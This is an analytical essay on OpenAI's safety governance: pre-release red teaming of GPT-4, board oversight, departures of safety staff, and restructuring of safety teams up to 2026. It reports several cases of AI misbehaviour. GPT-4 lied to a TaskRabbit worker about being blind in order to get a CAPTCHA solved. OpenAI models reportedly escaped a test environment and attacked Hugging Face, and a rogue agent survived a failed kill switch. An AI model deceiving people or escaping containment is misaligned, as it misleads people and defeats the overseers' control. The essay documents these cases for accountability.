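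OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it hired about 50 academics and other experts to attack the model over six months, a practice called red teaming (Financial Times, *OpenAI's red team*, 2023). Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, partly by connecting it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical suppliers.

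OpenAI published the results in a system card, a report on a model's risks and the safeguards against them. The testers concluded that the main weapons danger was GPT-4's ability to quickly gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. The card gave few examples, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with this part of the testing, said the team wanted to inform well-meaning readers without helping malicious ones. That policy is reasonable for nerve agents, but it means outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how bad the answers were.

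Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers. In one test, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The center judged that the model couldn't yet survive on its own. But it had tested early versions without training them for the tasks, so the result didn't fully apply to the model that customers got.

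Further training made GPT-4 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer forbidden requests. The testers had helped find the requests it needed to refuse. This suggests that the long gap before release made the product safer, at least against people who asked for dangerous things directly.

OpenAI had almost no outside standard for this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary framework for managing AI risks only in January 2023, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* notes. By then GPT-4 had been in testing for months, and OpenAI was judging both the model and whether its own tests were adequate.

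According to the system card, OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between AI companies, so it asked expert forecasters what might help. They thought that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the effect. Policy staff got OpenAI to ask the question and publish the answer, but the company did not wait the extra six months. It may have had good reasons, since a further delay would have kept a useful product from customers and the forecasters could have been wrong.

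### Could anyone stop a release?

OpenAI could restrict how small customers used its models. In 2021 it found that players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were writing sexual scenes involving children. It required the game's maker, Latitude, to act. Latitude introduced a filter, which angered many players because it also blocked innocent text. That September OpenAI cut off Jason Rohrer, a programmer whose chatbots could imitate dead relatives, after he refused to add filters and monitoring.

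Microsoft was a different kind of customer, because it supplied OpenAI's money and computers. The two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that October that they had set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial testing. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product. It said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

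Microsoft's account of Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, left out a test in India. Farrow and Marantz found that real users there had tried GPT-4 in Bing in 2022 without knowing it, and that the board had not approved the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays their finding that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway.

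In February 2023 Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature in India with "earlier models" since late 2020, according to Semafor. In June 2024 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by then, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and that the board had done nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. He later corrected himself and said that Bing had shown a small number of users results from an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand.

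Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 statements can both be true if it ran one long trial and added GPT-4 near the end. Microsoft may also have thought a small trial didn't count as a release. But the trial had real users, and Microsoft itself described the rules as dating from 2021 and covering the use of models in products.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it, and that OpenAI had changed from a research company into a product company (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). According to AIChief, she said the model posed no significant risk but that OpenAI needed to set good precedents before its technology became more powerful. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she gave her "speculative opinion" that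 the company handled safety better than Musk's xAI.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta reported that Microsoft's Sydney chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. It's unclear whether the complaint is connected to the test, because nobody has shown that GPT-4 wrote the replies, and an earlier model might have. Even so, users had warned Microsoft over two months before it launched Bing Chat to a wider public and the same kind of behaviour appeared.

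OpenAI also urged Microsoft to go slowly with that launch, because reducing the false and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Bing Chat gave its first users access to GPT-4 on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released the model and the system card describing its risks.

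In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company. Both statements were accurate but incomplete. OpenAI also had no control over Microsoft, which could deploy OpenAI's most powerful model to users against OpenAI's advice.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI's directors were supposed to be the last check. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that the directors heard about the Indian test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman and Brockman hadn't mentioned it. That winter, Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

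Toner told *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. She also said that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This shows how little say the directors had over what OpenAI released and when, though the launch may have seemed minor inside the company because the underlying model was already available to developers.

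Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's brief dismissal, replied that he was disappointed in Toner for returning to these issues. He pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion doesn't address whether Toner was right about the missing approvals.

Hagey also reports a dispute in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of the model. Altman told Murati that the legal department thought it didn't need the joint board's review, but when she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he didn't know where Altman had got that idea. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that at the trial she accused Altman more generally of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".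 Musk's lawyers used testimony from her, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). All three had fallen out with him, so they had some reason to remember him unfavorably. But Murati was running the launches herself, and a review board can't review models reliably if the people sending them disagree about which ones it has to see.

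The staff groups could test a model, publish its faults and help keep it in testing for months. There is no publicly known case from 2021 to 2023 of one of them blocking a model that OpenAI's executives wanted to release. Such a case might never have become public, since companies rarely announce products they decide not to launch.

In December 2023 OpenAI put in writing who would decide on model releases. According to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, an advisory group would review safety reports on the most advanced models and send them to the executives and the board. The executives would decide on releases, and the board could overrule them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had used its authority to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). That group has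 campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company.

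## How do the 2020–2021 departures compare with those of 2024?

When OpenAI put those release rules in writing, the alignment team that survived the 2020–2021 departures was already part of a larger group, the Superalignment team, which would last another five months. Sutskever and Leike had announced that team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

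According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said on Twitter that most of his existing team had joined the initiative. OpenAI also added people from other teams. The group that Christiano led in 2020 therefore lasted until May 2024, by then under its third name.

### Twenty percent of what?

In the announcement, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount". Researchers who study large models can do little without graphics processors, and keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with fewer of them to train its next product.

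Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and reported that the team never came close to receiving the promised 20 percent. It got its computing power through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Murati, whose promotion in 2020 had made safety a key part of her job, was among those deciding. Four employees later told Farrow and Marantz that the team had received 1 to 2 percent, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*.

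Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the 20 percent was to be calculated, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received a little over 4 percent in its ten months, and the reported 1 to 2 percent was less than half of that. The last reading would fit the reported figure, but OpenAI dissolved the team more than two years before most of its computing power would have arrived.

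It is also unclear what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If the employees meant OpenAI's total capacity in 2024, which had presumably grown, the same processors would have been a larger share of what the company had secured by July 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could have argued that other teams' use counted too. It didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and some of them may be the same people. But every source Kahn spoke to agreed that the team got nowhere near 20 percent, and no plausible adjustment to the figures would close so large a gap.

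Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and the staff's revolt brought Altman back. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the revolt and had no further part in running the team. He had been the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue for the team's share of computing power.

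### The resignations of 2024

Sutskever announced his exit in mid-May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike followed within days, but he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company.

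Altman and Brockman answered that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted safety to develop in harmony with capabilities, through rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building. Kahn read this as a move away from theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe. That was a reasonable position for a company, but it left little room for a team whose whole purpose was to prepare for models that didn't exist yet.

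More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo, who had quit the Governance team in April, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, meaning the long-term dangers of very capable AI, and that about 16 remained in August. He gave these figures to Sharon Goldman, whose *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) named eight of the people who had left: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo gives the names of 11 of the roughly 14 people who left by his estimate. Readers can't check by name his estimate of how many stayed.

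An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed Kokotajlo's numbers. Some well-known researchers would not have seen the departures as much of a loss. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought the danger to humanity was overhyped and AGI was decades away. But she adds that researchers worried about AGI had produced some of the best methods for stopping today's chatbots from writing malware or helping with bioweapons. OpenAI had good reason to know this, because RLHF was one of those methods.

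### The two episodes side by side

| | 2020–2021 departures | 2024 departures |
|---|---|---|
| Known size | 14 names | About 14 AGI safety staff by August, with more in the autumn |
| Share of the company | About an eighth | At most 2 percent |
| Most senior people | Two vice presidents, including the head of research | The chief scientist and another co-founder |
| Manner | Mostly as a group with a shared plan | Mostly one at a time over many months |
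| Destination | 12 of the 14 to Anthropic, which they were founding | Anthropic, Sutskever's new company, independent work |
| Public criticism at the time | Almost none | Open criticism from Leike and Kokotajlo |
| Exit terms | Secret promise never to criticise OpenAI, with vested shares at stake | The same, until the terms became public in May 2024 |
| Next head of alignment | Leike, from DeepMind, who stayed over three years | Schulman, from inside, who stayed about three months |
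| Alignment team | Kept and renamed | Dissolved |
| Research | Alignment continued, interpretability mostly stopped | Interpretability continued, the joint alignment programme ended |

The 2020–2021 departures took a larger share of OpenAI's staff than those of 2024, although the two losses look equal in number. OpenAI had somewhat more than a hundred employees at the end of 2020. More than 700 employees backed Altman's return in November 2023, so fourteen people were at most 2% of the staff by 2024, and probably less because the company was still hiring.

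The shares of safety staff who left in the two periods are misleadingly similar. Three of the seven members of the Reflection team, or 43 percent, had left by August 2022, and Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 47 percent. The first figure covers one research team over twenty months and comes from an employee's count that outsiders could partly check against a list of authors. The second covers everyone Kokotajlo, a former colleague, considered to be working on AGI safety, and most of those losses came within eight months. The monthly rate of loss was therefore probably higher in 2024. The counts of seven alignment researchers in 2020, thirty in 2022, thirty in early 2024 and sixteen that August should not be treated as one series, because Hilton's count for 2022 included people who trained current models to follow instructions, and Kokotajlo may have left many such people out.

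The 2024 departures were more serious by rank. Sutskever was a founder and chief scientist, and sat on the board until November 2023. But he had lost almost all of his power six months before he resigned, while Dario Amodei was still directing research in the month he left. Three directors who cared about AGI safety also lost their seats because of Altman's return. Kokotajlo said this "sort of sealed the deal" for him. The safety camp lost most of its influence in 2023, and many of its members left the following year.

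The way people left affected the problems OpenAI faced afterwards. The Anthropic founders left together to start one company, and they shared a view of how to build and release models. Kokotajlo said the 2024 resignations weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Leike and Sutskever resigned in the same week, and Leike, Kirchner and Schulman all went to Anthropic, so he may have understated how much one exit encouraged another. But nobody has shown that there was a joint plan, and Sutskever founded his own company.

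Leike attacked OpenAI in 2024, whereas OpenAI and Amodei exchanged compliments in 2020. Yet Amodei's notes, which came out in 2026, suggest that he was at least as angry in 2020 as Leike was in 2024. Speaking out also became less risky for people who left after OpenAI responded to Vox's exposure of its exit agreements in May 2024. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that the company was correcting its paperwork.

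The last three rows show opposite outcomes for the two periods. OpenAI lost its interpretability programme after the 2020–2021 departures but kept its alignment team. After the 2024 departures, it broke up the alignment team, while its interpretability researchers continued their work. Different kinds of people had also left. In 2021 Leike inherited people who knew the work, but by August 2024 OpenAI had lost Burns and Kirchner, primary authors of the weak-to-strong study, and Wu and Bills, who had worked on using GPT-4 to explain neurons. A new head of alignment would have had to rebuild much of the group.

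### Spreading the staff across the company

John Schulman took over alignment after Leike left. He knew the methods as well as anyone, and as a co-founder he had standing an outsider would have lacked. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, he moved to Anthropic in August and then, in February 2025, to Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Meyer writes that Schulman left OpenAI to focus more on safe AI. His short stay at Anthropic suggests this may not explain both moves.

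OpenAI didn't replace its superintelligence alignment team with a separate team of similar scale, and over the next two years it broke up or reorganized most of its other safety groups.

| Date | Group | What OpenAI did | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved it | About 25 people to other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Dissolved it | Economists to the new chief economist, the rest to various teams |
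| By April 2025 | Preparedness | Divided its work | Several teams, with a staff committee judging the risks |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Dissolved it after about 16 months | Seven people to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Merged it with research | Same teams under a new vice president |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Divided it by subject, in a disputed report | Senior staff in existing teams |

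AGI Readiness was Miles Brundage's team. He had stayed when Clark left in 2020, and he resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. His reasons differed from Leike's. Brundage said OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, and that people dismissed industry warnings about AI as hype. He had shown Altman a draft of his farewell post, and he still encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. OpenAI praised him and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he hesitated to accept in case this compromised his independence. His job had been shrinking for years, as Meyer notes, before OpenAI disbanded his team.

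Mission Alignment can hardly have been the replacement for Superalignment, though some accounts treat it as one. Altman announced the team on 25 September 2024, the same day that Murati said she was leaving. Its purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and it had seven people when OpenAI closed it. The old Reflection team was the same size but had a very different job. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July 2026.

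Johannes Heidecke left in the same week as Achiam. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems, the group responsible for safeguards, since 2024. Maxwell Zeff reported in *WIRED* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment and would oversee them as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese. Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, and that it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety work to influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

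The July merger returned OpenAI to an arrangement like that of December 2020, when it put Murati in charge of research, product and safety. Glaese's combined role was narrower because Brockman ran the product teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under someone who led research. But the merger kept the safety teams and changed only who they reported to, so listing it with the dissolved teams exaggerates what happened.

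The Preparedness team's case is less clear. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to track whether its models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Obsolete quoted a former senior employee who thought Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. By then, a spokesperson said, several teams shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

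In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim, as did other journalists. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that its reporters should have asked OpenAI first. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

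Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks, and that Scandinaro has moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. They disagree about whether specialists who share a boss two levels up are still a team. A regulator who wants to know who decided that a model was safe enough would care more about whether one person is responsible for the whole assessment. OpenAI's reply suggests that this person is Jain, who had many other duties in July as interim head of all of Safety Systems.

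In the same months OpenAI also lost Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. Not all of the turnover was about safety. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and replacing executives throughout the company, and one source told Axios that the changes were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI's heads of safety leave, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke had left because OpenAI wanted fewer safety checks.

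### Did 2024 repeat 2020?

In both cases, people who worried about catastrophe came to believe that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't keep their written commitments. Amodei could point to the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project, which he believed the Microsoft contract had made meaningless, and the Superalignment team could point to the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised. The evidence is better in the second case. Amodei's account of his confrontation with Altman depends heavily on his own notes, while several people told two sets of reporters that the computing power never came.

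The two groups wanted different things, though. Amodei had built GPT-3, worked on selling it, and got most of the computing power he asked for. He wanted control over when OpenAI scaled up and what it released. Leike's team was short of resources for research that brought in no revenue. When Amodei's group left, OpenAI lost people who could, and did, build a competing product. It could keep selling ChatGPT without the Superalignment researchers, which is perhaps why it made less effort to replace them.

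The 2024 departures were partly a consequence of those in 2020. Many of the people who resigned in 2024 had made OpenAI's recovery from the earlier departures possible. Leike had come in 2021 to fill Christiano's place, Kokotajlo had joined policy research in 2022 after it lost its director, and Wu and Brundage had stayed when their leaders left. OpenAI had rebuilt with researchers who held much the same fears as the people they replaced, as Hao observed, and Anthropic now offered them jobs.

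The two sets of departures are only partly alike, because the board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 had no equivalent in the first episode. In 2020, someone who disagreed with Altman could still hope that the directors would restrain him, but that was hard to believe after he had defeated them. Kokotajlo said his doubts had begun before the firing, and that in retrospect he should have left then. Without the crisis, some of the others who left in 2024 might well have stayed longer.

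### Does spreading safety staff weaken their work?

Critics of OpenAI often take it for granted that a safety team reporting to the head of research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Staff find it hard to tell their own boss that the boss's model isn't ready. Long-term research is also at risk, because a team judged on the next release will drop studies of how to supervise superhuman models first when time is short, and nobody outside the team will notice.

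The argument for embedding safety staff is that the people who write a risk assessment need to know the model well. A biosecurity specialist who works with the engineers can see a dangerous ability appear during training and suggest a change while it's still easy to make. TNW criticized the change to Preparedness but conceded that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered it an improvement.

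Superalignment's history suggests that making a safety team separate is not enough. The team was as separate as one at OpenAI could be, with its own mission, a founder in charge and a public claim to a fifth of the computing power, yet executives still turned down its requests. A team that controls neither its budget nor releases has little real independence, and a well-placed researcher inside a product group might get more done.

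Neither view is easy to test against results, because the models changed as fast as the teams. Testing time is one measure. GPT-4 spent more than six months in testing before its release in 2023, whereas staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, according to sources cited by Meyer. OpenAI presented GPT-4o in the same week of May 2024 in which Leike resigned, so the rushed tests took place while Superalignment still existed and weren't a result of breaking up the safety teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't very fair and that OpenAI's safety practices were still rigorous. The pressure on testing evidently began before most of the reorganisations and may have led to them as well.

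The events of August 2026 suggest the opposite. Early that month OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the kind of decision the Preparedness team existed to inform. If the *Financial Times* was right, OpenAI had divided the team a week or two before, so somebody still had the power to slow a model down after the split. But that is too short a time to judge a new structure, and the old team may have done the work behind the decision. OpenAI's models had also just escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made caution much easier to argue for.

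OpenAI's 2025 arrangement was, on paper, a sensible answer to this problem. Several teams did the technical work, but a single staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judged the risks. Members were to take turns leading it for a year at a time, starting with Sandhini Agarwal from the old policy team. Specialists could then work closely with the models without having to judge their own colleagues' work. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the arrangement worked. OpenAI's published framework didn't name the committee's members, and one former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised". Agarwal left in July 2026, shortly before the reported changes to Preparedness.

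Spreading people across teams has probably done the most harm to the research Superalignment was created for. Kokotajlo said in 2024 that some of its former members could continue similar work in their new teams, and the later interpretability papers show that long-term research didn't stop. But OpenAI gave up the only group that had a deadline for solving the alignment of superintelligence and a promise, though poorly kept, of computing power for the work. The case that spreading people out harmed tests of current models is much weaker, since those tests depend on access to the models and on someone having the authority to act on the results.

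David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said little about how the company was organised. In an essay for *The Atlantic* he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He objected that it fixed problems only after they appeared, citing examples such as the Hugging Face attack and a kill switch that had failed to stop a rogue agent. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. If he is right, changing which vice president the safety staff report to makes only a modest difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published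 in November, does describe layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

Christiano's return in September 2026 gave OpenAI a safety expert outside the management structure. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation gave him a vote only on its own board and made him an observer on the company's. The foundation's safety committee oversees the whole of OpenAI, so he doesn't depend on Glaese or Chen for his position. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the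 company by behaviour and results they can verify.
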